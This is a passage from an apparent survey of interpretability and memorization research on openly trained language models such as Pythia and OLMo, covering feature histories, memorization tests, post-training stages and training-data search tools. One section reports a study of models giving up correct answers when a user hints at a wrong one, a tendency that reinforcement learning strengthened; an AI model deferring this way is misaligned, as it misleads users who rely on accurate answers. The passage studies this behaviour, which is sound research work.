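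To find out which features mattered for agreement, the team estimated how much setting each one to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. It used integrated gradients for this, as Tigges and colleagues did for edges. If $I_{i,c}$ is the effect of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$, the feature's relative effect there is

$$r_{i,c} = \frac{|I_{i,c}|}{\sum_{c'} |I_{i,c'}|}.$$

A feature that responded to the word ending "-ans" had relative effects of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. The corresponding effects were 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 for a feature that responded to plural nouns referring to people, and 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 for one that responded to prepositions. The important features shifted from particular word pieces towards grammatical categories, and they kept changing after accuracy had levelled off.

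The relative effect does not show how large an effect is. Effects of 0.002 and 0.008 give the same ratio as 0.2 and 0.8, so Bayazit and colleagues first selected the features with the largest effects. They labelled these features by reading the text that most activated each one. This method is partly subjective, and features from early checkpoints were harder to label. Because of the shared activations, if a feature gradually begins to respond to different words, the crosscoder may represent it as one feature that disappears and another that appears.

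### Feature histories and the untrained model

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained a separate SAE for each of seven checkpoints, at four layers of Pythia-160M and four of Pythia-410M. They matched features between neighbouring checkpoints by comparing their activations on 20,000 tokens, and counted two features as the same if the correlation was at least 0.5. They called a feature a persistent carrier if it was stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 persistent carriers in the 160M model and 49 in the 410M model. By step 1,000, 73% of those in the 160M model and 59% of those in the 410M model were already present.

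The team reports that new features appeared about 40 times faster per step in the first 1,000 steps than afterwards. Much of the difference could come from checkpoint spacing, because a feature that appears and disappears between two checkpoints is never counted. The first interval is 1,000 steps long and the next is 9,000.

To test whether the persistent features matter more, the team removed all of them at once and compared the result with removing other groups of similar size:

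| Features removed | Increase in loss, 160M | Increase in loss, 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Similarly broad features that did not persist | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Narrow features | −0.01 | 0.24 |

The difference between the first two groups is clear in the 410M model, but in the 160M model the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.51 to 1.26 and 0.27 to 0.90). Nearly all of the effect in the 160M model came from 19 persistent features that were hard to interpret, many of which responded to encoding errors and fragments of characters. Removing those 19 raised the loss by 0.91, while removing the 32 that were easier to interpret raised it by only 0.001.

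Stecher and colleagues also tried to predict which features at step 1,000 would persist. Given one future carrier from the 160M model and one other feature, their predictor ranked the carrier higher about four times in five. But only 1.2% of the features were future carriers, so most of the features it ranked highest were still false positives. Of the top 37, 4 were future carriers, about nine times as many as expected by chance.

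About a third of the eventual carriers were already weakly active at step 0, before any training, so Pythia's step-0 checkpoint is a useful control. It has the same architecture and tokenizer as the trained model but random weights, and any result that also appears there cannot be evidence of something the model learned.

This control is especially important for SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well on automated tests of interpretability as those from trained transformers. Even a random network gives each token its own vector, so an SAE can find a direction that responds to one word, and that direction is easy to label. Bayazit and colleagues cite earlier work on board-game models in which SAEs did poorly on random networks.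 The results may differ because a random network keeps information about which token it received but hasn't been trained to represent the state of a game.

A clear label does not show that training created a feature. A researcher can train an SAE on the step 0 checkpoint with the same settings to check whether the feature is already there. Stronger evidence comes from testing whether the feature affects the trained model's answers, as Bayazit and colleagues did for subject–verb agreement.

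### Information that is readable but does not steer the model

Information can also be present in a model's internal vectors without affecting its answers. Xun tested this in six Pythia sizes from 160M to 12B, at eight checkpoints and on four kinds of tasks. For each combination, Xun trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find a direction in the residual stream that separates two kinds of input. Xun then added that direction to the residual stream to see whether this pushed the model towards the right answer, and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same length.

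The probes separated the inputs almost perfectly from step 1,000 at every model size, but the models' own outputs took much longer to do so. In the 12B model, the chance that the output ranked a random positive example above a random negative one rose from 52% to 91% over training. Adding the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It was harmful in four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, and helpful only in the 12B model at step 8,000. That benefit was gone by step 16,000. At the significance threshold used, about two of the 48 tests would look significant by chance.

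Xun's evidence suggests that a direction that is good for reading information is often poor for changing the answer. It doesn't support Xun's stronger conclusion, that information becomes readable before it becomes causal. Steering along these directions had no clear effect even at the end of training, so the study never observed them becoming causal. The claim about order is based on 11 of the 192 combinations of model, checkpoint and task, and Xun selected those 11 because their milestones followed a set order. The results for both of Xun's preregistered hypotheses, about model size and training time, were indeterminate.

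The steering test was also less sensitive in larger models. The largest average effect anywhere was 0.016, smaller than the typical effect of a random direction in the 6.9B and 12B models (0.029 and 0.033). Xun changed only one direction at one place in the network, so other interventions might work. The study also has no step-0 control. The probes were already nearly perfect at the first checkpoint tested, so they may have been detecting differences between the input tokens that even an untrained Pythia would preserve.

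## Memorization studied through known training sequences

Researchers can use Pythia's checkpoints to find when a model acquires an ability. They can also use the training record to study what a model retains of a particular passage. Language models sometimes reproduce training text word for word, which can infringe copyright or reveal personal information.

### How researchers test for memorization

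A model has $(k, l)$-memorized a passage if, given $k$ tokens of it as a prompt, it produces the next $l$ tokens exactly. The model decodes greedily, meaning that it always outputs the most probable token. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, also give partial scores:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \mathbf{1}[S_{k+i} = G_{k+i}],$$

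where $S$ is the training text, $G$ is the model's output, and each term is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the training text is "The committee will meet again on Tuesday at noon in the library", with one token per word. With $k = 4$ and $l = 6$, the prompt is "The committee will meet". Three models might continue it as follows:

| Model | Continuation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | again on Tuesday at noon in | 1 |
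| B | again on Thursday at noon in | 5/6 |
| C | again here on Tuesday at noon | 1/6 |

Only model A has memorized the passage. Model C produces five of the six right words, but the extra "here" shifts the rest out of place.

According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), most tests use greedy decoding or a single query, which may not match how people use a model. An alternative is to sample the model's output and measure how many queries it takes, on average, to recover a training passage. Suppose that in a 32-token passage, the model gives the right token a probability of 99% at 31 positions, but at the remaining position gives it 45% and a wrong token 50%. Greedy decoding always fails because it picks the wrong token at that position, but sampling reproduces the passage about one time in three ($0.99^{31} \times 0.45 \approx 0.33$).

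Exact matching is also fragile. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, sampled sequences from the 2023 list of those memorized by Pythia and could not reproduce about 10–20% of them. Only a small fraction of the tokens in those sequences differed, probably because of small numerical differences between hardware and software setups.

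If a model's training data are private, outside researchers can only guess whether a passage it reproduces came from those data. They also can't measure how often the model memorizes text, because they don't know which passages it was trained on but didn't memorize. With Pythia, they can test known training sequences, including at checkpoints from before the model was trained on them.

### Data order and the Poisson model

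In the original Pythia study, Biderman and colleagues tested whether a model is more likely to memorize text from late in training, since fewer updates follow that could change what it learned. They set $k$ and $l$ to 32, a choice they call largely arbitrary, and tested only the first 64 tokens of every training sequence, about 3% of the text. Testing every reasonable pair of $k$ and $l$ would have taken about as much compute as retraining the models.

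They then counted the memorized sequences in each batch of 512 and compared the counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate $\lambda$:

$$P(N = n) = \frac{\lambda^n e^{-\lambda}}{n!}.$$

If $\lambda$ were 4, about 2% of batches would contain no memorized sequences, 20% would contain exactly four, and fewer than 1% would contain ten or more. The distribution fitted both 12B models very closely. Biderman and colleagues conclude that the order of the training data has little effect on memorization, so a developer cannot prevent it by moving sensitive text to the start or end of training. They still recommend putting sensitive text at the start, because this gives the developer more time to notice that the model has memorized it.

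A good fit does not rule out a modest trend, because the comparison ignores the order of the counts. Suppose the average count rose steadily from 3.6 to 4.4 over training. The variance of the counts would be 4.05 instead of 4, which would be hard to see in such a plot, but the last batches would contain 22% more memorized sequences than the first. Duplicates could also hide an effect of position, because when copies of a passage occur throughout training, the position of any one copy matters little, even if position matters for a passage that occurs only once.

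### What the model would have done without the passage

A model can also complete a passage because the text is predictable, even if it never trained on it. The extraction test is valid only if the model would have failed without that training, which is a reasonable assumption for a long, complex passage but not for a list of consecutive numbers. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies counterfactual memorization, which is the difference that training on a passage makes to the model's ability to predict it.

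Nobody can observe how the same model would have turned out without the passage. Earlier studies trained many models with and without it, which is expensive and measures the average behaviour of an architecture rather than one particular model. Lesci and colleagues instead borrow a method from economics called difference-in-differences. They measure how much the model improves on the training sequences in a batch and subtract its improvement on held-out sequences over the same period:

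$$\hat{\tau} = (\bar{Y}^{\text{trained}}_{\text{after}} - \bar{Y}^{\text{trained}}_{\text{before}}) - (\bar{Y}^{\text{held out}}_{\text{after}} - \bar{Y}^{\text{held out}}_{\text{before}}).$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the average log-likelihood of a whole sequence, which is higher when the model predicts it better. With invented numbers:

| Sequences | Before training on the batch | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
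| In the batch | −5,100 | −5,040 | +60 |
| Held out | −5,060 | −5,020 | +40 |

The estimate is $60 - 40 = 20$. The sequences in this batch were harder from the start, so comparing only the "after" scores would give −20, as if training on the sequences had made the model worse at predicting them.

The method assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount on average if the model had not trained on the batch. It also assumes that the batch has no effect before the model trains on it. Near-copies in earlier batches could blur the comparison, so Lesci and colleagues used the deduplicated Pythia models and stopped at step 95,000, before the text repeats. Since checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, they treated all the text used between two checkpoints as one large batch. They sampled 100 sequences from each large batch, plus 2,000 held-out sequences.

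The immediate effect of training on a batch was larger early in training and roughly followed the learning rate. Much of this effect then faded, and the remainder levelled off after about 25,000 steps. At the end of the first pass through the data, the most recent batches had the strongest effects. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large updates early in training overwrite earlier information, while the smaller updates near the end leave more of it intact. Memorization was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and the 70M model showed no lasting effect. The pattern over training in the 410M model was a good predictor of the pattern in the 12B model.

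Lesci and colleagues therefore recommend putting text early in training if the model should learn from it but not memorize it, whereas the Pythia study found that moving text makes no difference. They attribute the disagreement to different measures and statistical methods, and both results could be correct. An effect of 20 over a sequence of 2,048 tokens is only about 0.01 per token, which would rarely change the model's most probable token. So position could affect how well a model predicts its training text but have little effect on how often it reproduces 32 tokens exactly.

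### Predicting which sequences a large model will memorize

Before an expensive training run, a developer would like to know whether the model will memorize a given sensitive passage. Biderman and colleagues used the sequences that smaller models and earlier checkpoints had memorized to predict which ones the finished 12B model would memorize. Here, precision is the share of predicted sequences that the 12B model did memorize, and recall is the share of its memorized sequences that they predicted.

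| Predictor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M model | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| Finished 1.4B model | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| Finished 6.9B model | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12B model after 16% of training | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 12B model after 58% of training | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| 12B model after 86% of training | 94.3% | 91.6% |

An early draft of the study reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of a coding error, and these are the corrected figures.

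If a small model has memorized a passage, the 12B model almost certainly will too. But a developer who wants to keep a passage private needs high recall, meaning a test that catches most of the passages the 12B model will memorize. The 1.4B model had not memorized 446 of every 1,000 sequences that the 12B model memorized. Training the 6.9B model takes about as much computation as 58% of the 12B model's training, and it gives better recall than the 12B checkpoint at that stage. Both methods use more than half the computation of the final run and still miss at least a fifth of the memorized sequences.

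These figures come only from Pythia. Another group has since built *Hubble* (2025), a model suite for studying memorization.

Eichin and colleagues made better early predictions of memorization by using more information from each checkpoint. At step 10,000 of Pythia 1B, 7% of the way through training, a classifier based on the model's loss on a sequence reached 84.4% accuracy. Adding measurements of how training updates affect that sequence raised this to 90.6%. However, the test had only 128 sequences, half of them memorized, and memorized sequences could be much rarer in a full corpus. If 1% of sequences were memorized and the classifier were right 90% of the time on both memorized and non-memorized sequences, only about 8% of the sequences it flagged would be memorized. The extra measurements also require too much computation to use on all the training data.

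### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

A software licence that appears thousands of times and a list of consecutive numbers can both pass the extraction test, but for different reasons. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, divide memorized sequences into three groups:

| Kind | Rule | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | At least six copies in the training data | Software licences, religious texts, website boilerplate |
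| Reconstruction | Fewer copies, but the text repeats or counts upwards | "Go Go Go", numbered lists |
| Recollection | Everything else | Unusual versions of legal or religious texts |

The threshold is six because memorized and unmemorized sequences with about six copies differ most in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. Among sequences with many more copies, perplexity hardly distinguishes the two groups.

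Prashanth and colleagues applied these rules to the deduplicated Pythia models, leaving out the 160M model because its data looked anomalous. Recitation made up most of the memorized text at every size. This was possible because deduplication had removed near-identical documents but left some repeated passages. Recollection grew fastest with model size, from 4.5% of memorized sequences in the 70M model to 11.3% in the 12B model. Its share also grew during the 12B model's training, so repeated exposure to common passages can't be the only reason models memorize more over time.

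The groups also differ in what predicts memorization. Additional copies make a rare sequence more likely to be memorized but matter little once there are more than five. Rare tokens make recollection less likely. For recitation and recollection, a sequence is more likely to be memorized if an unusual prompt is followed by a predictable continuation, perhaps because such a prompt identifies one specific passage.

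### Can a model memorize a passage after seeing it once?

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argue in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that when a model seems to have memorized text after a single exposure, it probably hasn't. In their sample, 94% of the sequences memorized by Pythia 6.9B appeared at least once in every 5 million training examples. They read through the other 6% and found that, of those, 54% followed a template, 21% were slight variants of other text, 17% contained a pattern such as an ordered list, and 8% combined common phrases. In some cases, a checkpoint saved before the passage appeared in training could already complete it.

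Huang and colleagues then inserted new text into Pythia's training data. They collected 100 passages of 256 tokens each from web pages published after the Pile, and checked that the passages overlapped little with it. Starting from a checkpoint, they trained one copy of the model on the original data and another on the same data with some of these passages inserted. The first copy is the kind of control that the pronoun experiment described earlier lacked.

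To test a single exposure, the team inserted a passage once and trained the 6.9B model for 200 steps. At best, the model reproduced about 12 consecutive tokens, or about 5 if the team had shuffled the passage's tokens. The team used batches of 128 sequences for this test. Larger batches weakened the effect, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. The experiment is good evidence that Pythia models up to this size do not memorize ordinary passages after one exposure, but it does not rule out a few exceptions.

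With 20 to 40 exposures, later checkpoints memorized longer stretches than earlier ones, and the 2.8B model memorized more than the 160M model. This may be consistent with Lesci and colleagues' finding that training has a larger immediate effect early on. A later checkpoint already predicts most of a new passage well, so a smaller improvement may be enough for it to reproduce the passage exactly.

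### Whether memorized text has a location

If a model stored a memorized passage in a few identifiable weights, a developer could delete it without harming the rest of the model. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) looked for such weights in GPT-Neo 125M, an earlier EleutherAI model also trained on the Pile. They prompted it with 50 tokens from each of 13,450 paragraphs and counted a paragraph as memorized if the model got the next 50 tokens all correct, which it did for 442 of them.

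The team measured the gradient of a paragraph's loss with respect to the weights in each part of the network. Memorized paragraphs had larger gradients in the lower layers than other paragraphs did. Attention head 2 in layer 1 stood out. It attends mainly to rare tokens, which can trigger recall. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email" about 20 tokens before the continuation reduced the number of correct tokens from 50 to 5.

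Stoehr and colleagues then tried to remove the memorized text by training the model to predict memorized paragraphs less well while keeping its predictions on other paragraphs the same. Updating only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients removed more memorized text, and did less damage, than updating all the weights. Updating a random 0.1% had little effect. This is causal evidence that the selected weights matter. The team still found it hard to leave other paragraphs unchanged.

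Eichin and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia. At a series of checkpoints, they simulated a training update and calculated how each part of it would change the loss on a given sequence. Updates from the sequence itself improved the model's predictions mostly through the lower layers. Updates from other training data tended to undo this improvement for sequences with more than five copies, but had little effect on average for rarer memorized sequences. This could explain why the model needs repeated exposure to memorize some passages but not others.

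Setting at most 0.02% of Pythia 1B's parameters to zero almost eliminated exact reproduction of the 64 memorized sequences, while the loss on other text rose only slightly. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough. But exact reproduction is easy to disrupt, since one wrong token in 32 counts as a failure, and a model that fails may still produce most of the passage. The team did not establish how these changes affect the model's other abilities.

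An ablation that disrupts all the memorized sequences at once shows that they depend on some shared component, but not that each sequence has its own location. To show that, a researcher would have to remove one sequence and leave the others intact. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes a benchmark by Chang and colleagues in which removing the neurons identified for one memorized sequence often affected others.

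Huang and colleagues argue that models produce memorized text largely through their general language ability. When they replaced the prompt's internal vectors with vectors from random text, only some of the memorized tokens changed. The model could predict the rest without the replaced information, much as it would predict ordinary text. They also found that methods for removing memorized text often failed and made the model worse in general.

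Another approach looks for directions in the space of all weights instead of particular heads or neurons. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) ranks directions by curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move along a direction. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single memorized sequence and 0 for 999 others, while another has a curvature of 5 for all 1,000. Their average curvatures are 0.1 and 5. Across the whole dataset, the loss therefore bends very little along a direction that matters for only one passage, and more sharply along one that many texts share.

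Removing the flattest directions strongly reduced recitation without requiring a list of the passages to remove, and the language models remained coherent. They could still mostly reason logically without numbers and answer questions from a supplied text, but they became disproportionately worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without a source text. A developer who uses this method to stop a model from reciting its training data may therefore also remove knowledge that users need.

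## OLMo: a model released with its whole training pipeline

Pythia's training record covers only pretraining, and its models are weak by current standards. Ai2 wanted OLMo to be as open as Pythia but competitive with other models of its size. Ai2 has also extended OLMo's training record to the later stages that produce chat and reasoning models.

### What each release contains

| Release | Sizes | Training tokens | Main corpus | Stages after pretraining |
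|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (2024) | 1B, 7B | 2T to 2.46T | Dolma | Instruction and preference tuning for the 7B model |
| OLMo 2 (report 2025) | 7B, 13B, 32B | 4.05T, 5.6T, 6.6T | OLMo 2 Mix | Mid-training, instruction tuning, preference tuning, reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 (November 2025) | 7B, 32B | About 6T | Dolma 3 | The same, plus long-context training and separate reasoning and chat models |
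| Olmo Hybrid (March 2026) | 7B | 6T | Dolma 3 | Mid-training, long-context training, instruction tuning |

Groeneveld and colleagues took the first OLMo's training text from Dolma, a public corpus of 2.67 trillion tokens, about four fifths of it from web pages. They released more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, along with the code, the training logs and tools for reconstructing each batch. Each step covers about 4.2 million tokens, twice as many as in Pythia, so neighbouring checkpoints are also twice as far apart in tokens.

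The training code joined the documents, cut the result into sequences of 2,048 tokens and then shuffled the sequences. A scientific paper of 10,000 tokens therefore ends up in five or six sequences, which are used at unrelated points in training. A researcher who wants a checkpoint from before the model was trained on any of the paper has to look up when each of those sequences was used.

Ai2 trained 7B models on both AMD and NVIDIA chips, and the models had nearly identical benchmark results after 2 trillion tokens. The runs used the same data order, though slightly different batch sizes, so researchers can check whether a circuit in one model also appears in another trained on the same text.

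OLMo 2 added mid-training, a shorter stage that uses selected web pages, academic papers, instruction data and synthetic mathematics while the learning rate falls to zero. For the 7B model, Walsh and colleagues ran this stage three times on 50 billion tokens each, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the three sets of weights. The published base model is that average, so no single training run produced it. A researcher can track an attention head to the end of each run, but there are no checkpoints between the runs and the average, because averaging involves no training.

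For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues added a training stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens that extends the context to about 65,000 tokens. They report that the 32B reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 graphics cards, which they price at $2.75 million. Ten seeds, the number in PolyPythias, would therefore cost over $27 million at that size.

The next release, Olmo Hybrid, replaced three quarters of Olmo 3's layers, those that can attend only to a window of recent tokens, with recurrent layers, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid*. Ai2 calls this a controlled comparison with Olmo 3 7B and reports that the hybrid reached the same MMLU score with 49% fewer tokens. However, the hybrid also used the improved data mix from the 32B model, so the architecture may not be the only cause. Olmicro, described earlier, has a similar design with 275 million parameters.

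### Stronger models but a changing recipe

The first 7B OLMo averaged 69.3% on eight common benchmarks, compared with 63.0% for Pythia 6.9B. Later gains were much larger. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32B OLMo 2 chat model scored 49.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 96.2%. Researchers can therefore use Olmo, but not Pythia, to study multi-step reasoning in a model whose training data they can read.

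To get these gains, Ai2 changed the corpus, tokenizer, context length, position encoding and normalization between OLMo and OLMo 2. If a circuit appears in one generation and not the next, any of these changes could be the reason. Models within a generation also differ in more than size. The 13B OLMo 2 model was trained with a peak learning rate three times that of the 7B model, and the 32B model's 40 attention heads share eight sets of keys and values. Pythia remains the better choice for isolating the effect of size.

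One of the changes also affects ablation. GPT-2 and Pythia normalize the input to each layer's attention heads, while OLMo 2 normalizes their combined output before adding it to the residual stream:

$$h' = h + \text{RMSNorm}(\text{Attention}(h)).$$

RMSNorm divides a vector by the square root of its mean squared entry. Suppose a layer has two heads, which write $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. Their sum is $(3, 4)$, which RMSNorm turns into about $(0.85, 1.13)$, ignoring a learned rescaling. If a researcher ablates the second head, only $(3, 0)$ remains, and it becomes about $(1.41, 0)$, so the first head's contribution grows by 67%. An ablation in OLMo 2 can therefore change the output partly by rescaling the heads that remain.

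### Why checkpoints from the later stages matter

OLMo 2's post-training has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. A researcher who has only the base model and the finished chat model cannot tell which stage caused a difference between them. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that a lack of models with checkpoints at each stage had limited such research, and names OLMo as a notable exception.

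Which post-training stage changes a behaviour most depends on the behaviour. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, measured how far a model's replies adopt the user's variety of English, on a scale where 0 means not at all and 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do. For British spelling, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.171 before post-training, 0.120 after SFT, 0.058 after DPO and 0.060 after RLVR, so the whole decline came during SFT and DPO. For recalling information from the prompt, nearly all of the improvement came during SFT. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports 194 failures in 400 attempts by the same base model, then 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR.

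Post-training can also change how a model uses information it already represents. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Linear probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. In the two models with checkpoints for each stage, the answers got worse during SFT. Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged whether negated statements were true. Probes scored at or near ceiling in every model, and post-training corrected the answers of several base models that had not used this information.

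The name "base model" can mislead, because OLMo 2's base model saw instruction data during mid-training, and Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data. To find out whether ordinary text produced a feature, a researcher needs a checkpoint from before mid-training. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), SFT for Olmo 3's chat model starts from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint, so the two models are not independent branches. The separate RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO, so researchers can use them to study reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model.

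The released data and code also let outsiders repeat a stage of training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes post-training runs that use Ai2's own scripts. The RLVR commands are the originals except for details such as names and file paths. Kou and colleagues repeated DPO on the 1B model but added preference pairs in which the better answer used the user's dialect. Adding up to 20,000 pairs had no clear effect, but adding 60,000, a third of all the pairs, made replies adopt the dialect more often. This experiment gives causal evidence about the data's effect, which comparing published checkpoints cannot give.

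### One circuit followed from base model to reinforcement learning

Language models often give up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) asked which stage of training produces this behaviour. They used multiple-choice questions with and without a cue such as "I think the answer is B", where B is wrong. They defined susceptibility as how much the cue raises the probability of B.

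To find the attention heads responsible, they patched each head's output at the last token with its value from the uncued prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, patching the best eight heads together reversed 69–92% of the answers that the cues had changed. These figures cover four types of cue, including a fake earlier answer and an irrelevant fact about the wrong option. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

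Post-training does not seem to have created these heads. When Gupta and colleagues copied the heads' query and output weights from a base model into its post-trained version, the post-trained model followed cues about as often as before. Most of the base models they tested already followed cues in plain text, and post-training significantly reduced the behaviour in that format in four of six models. In OLMo 2, the share of correct answers that a cue changed rose from 33% to 43%, but the increase was not significant when the team scored generated text instead of answer probabilities.

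Gupta and colleagues then tested what reinforcement learning adds by comparing DPO and final checkpoints from OLMo 2 and from Tülu 3, a set of models that Ai2 post-trained from Llama 3.1. Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the increases were significant after correction for multiple tests. The exception was Tülu 3 70B, but reinforcement learning had changed its weights 45 times less than those of the 8B model, so this result is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning has no effect.

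To locate the change, the team ran one checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers and left everything else alone. The share of the difference that the swap moves is

$$M = \frac{s_{\text{swapped}} - s_{\text{own}}}{s_{\text{donor}} - s_{\text{own}}},$$

where $s$ is susceptibility and the donor is the checkpoint that supplies the attention patterns. With invented numbers, suppose susceptibility is 0.20 after DPO and 0.30 after reinforcement learning. If the DPO checkpoint reaches 0.27 with the later checkpoint's attention, then $M$ is 0.7. For suggested answers, the measured values were between 0.61 and 0.73 in OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whichever checkpoint received the swap.

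In the control experiments on Tülu, some random sets of six layers moved 63–74% of the difference, so the result failed a test that the team had set in advance. Those sets all included layer 17, which contains an important head in the circuit. For each model, the team then drew 20 new random sets that avoided the circuit's main layers, and each set moved less than 30%. These new controls support the result, but the team designed them after seeing the results of the first ones.

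The swap shows where much of the difference between the two checkpoints takes effect, but not which training examples caused it. The circuit also plays only a modest role when models write free-form answers.

### Searching trillions of tokens with a suffix array

To connect an output with training text, a researcher must first find the text. Scanning several trillion tokens for every query would be too slow, so Infini-gram, a search engine that Jiacheng Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a suffix array. This works like an alphabetical index of every position in the corpus.

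Take a corpus of nine words, numbered from zero: "the dog saw the cat and the dog ran". The suffix at a position is all the text from there to the end. Sorting the suffixes alphabetically gives:

| Rank | Position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | and the dog ran |
| 1 | 4 | cat and the dog ran |
| 2 | 7 | dog ran |
| 3 | 1 | dog saw the cat … |
| 4 | 8 | ran |
| 5 | 2 | saw the cat … |
| 6 | 3 | the cat and … |
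| 7 | 6 | the dog ran |
| 8 | 0 | the dog saw … |

The array stores only the positions: 5, 4, 7, 1, 8, 2, 3, 6, 0. All suffixes that begin with the same phrase are next to each other, so a search for "the dog" only has to find the first and last suffixes that begin with it, at ranks 7 and 8. The phrase therefore occurs $8 - 7 + 1 = 2$ times, at positions 6 and 0.

Binary search finds each end by repeatedly comparing the phrase with the middle suffix of the remaining list and discarding half. In a corpus of 4 trillion tokens, this takes about 42 comparisons for each end, since $2^{42}$ is about 4.4 trillion. Each position needs about 42 bits, so the array takes up at least 21 terabytes, but it can stay on disk because a search reads only a tiny part of it.

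### From a model's answer to matching passages

Ai2's OLMoTrace uses infini-gram to find parts of an OLMo model's answer in its training data, including the data for post-training. It works in five steps:

1. For each starting point in the answer, find the longest run of tokens that occurs word for word in the training data. Discard runs that start or end inside a word, cross a sentence boundary or lie within a longer match.
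2. Keep the most distinctive matches. OLMoTrace multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps those with the lowest products, which favours long matches and rare words.
3. Retrieve a limited number of training documents that contain each match.
4. Merge overlapping matches, and merge passages that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many important words they share with the user's prompt and the whole answer.

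The first step can find the longest match with one search of the sorted list, rather than a separate search for every possible length. Suppose a model trained on the nine-word corpus writes "saw the cat sleeping". This phrase would come just after the suffix at rank 5, "saw the cat and the dog ran". The longest match must be with one of the neighbouring suffixes, and here it is "saw the cat".

A verbatim match in OLMoTrace does not show that the matching passage caused the model's output, so Ai2 goes too far when it claims in its Olmo 3 announcement that users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why". The model may have learned the phrase from thousands of other documents, or put it together from ordinary grammar and common words. If it learned a fact from a differently worded passage, OLMoTrace will miss the real source and may show an irrelevant document that happens to share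 a phrase. To establish a cause, researchers have to compare training with and without the passage, as Huang and colleagues did with Pythia, and they can use OLMoTrace to find passages to test.

### Other fully open families

Several other groups release their training data and code as well as their weights. Each offers something different for interpretability:

| Family | Sizes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
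| Marin (Stanford) | 8B, 32B | A public record of experiments, including failed ones, which can help to explain sudden changes during training |
| Apertus (Swiss AI) | 8B, 70B | Training text in more than 1,000 languages, and a training loss that leaves out some tokens to reduce memorization |
| SmolLM (Hugging Face) | 135M to 3B | Recent designs small enough for cheap experiments, with checkpoints from several stages of the 3B model |
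| LLM360 | 7B to 70B | 360 checkpoints of the 7B Amber model, each matched to its portion of the training data |

Ettinger and colleagues report that LLM360's K2-V2 chat model scored 94.5% on MATH, compared with 36.2% for Apertus. K2-V2 is therefore the better of these two 70B models for studying mathematical reasoning, while Apertus is more useful for testing whether a circuit found in English also works in other languages.

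## Linking behaviour and internals to training data

Data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a model's output or internal structure. Searching the training data for matching text is not enough, because a passage that matches a model's answer may have had no part in producing it, and an attention head has no matching passage to find. Researchers can count how often the training text mentions something and compare the counts with what the model learned. They can also use gradients to estimate how the model would have turned out with different data, or change the data and train again. Retraining gives the strongest evidence of a cause because it is the only one of these methods that changes the data, but it takes the most compute, so most studies rely on counts or gradients.

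### Term frequency and accuracy in Pythia

In the original Pythia study, Biderman and colleagues asked when in training a model starts to do better on terms that occur often in its training text. They used prompts such as "What is 23 times 7?", with a first number from 0 to 99 and a second from 1 to 50. For each first number, they averaged the model's accuracy over the second numbers and compared this average with how often the first number had occurred in the training text up to the checkpoint being tested. For TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, they counted how often the main entities in a question and its answer appeared together in a training sequence.

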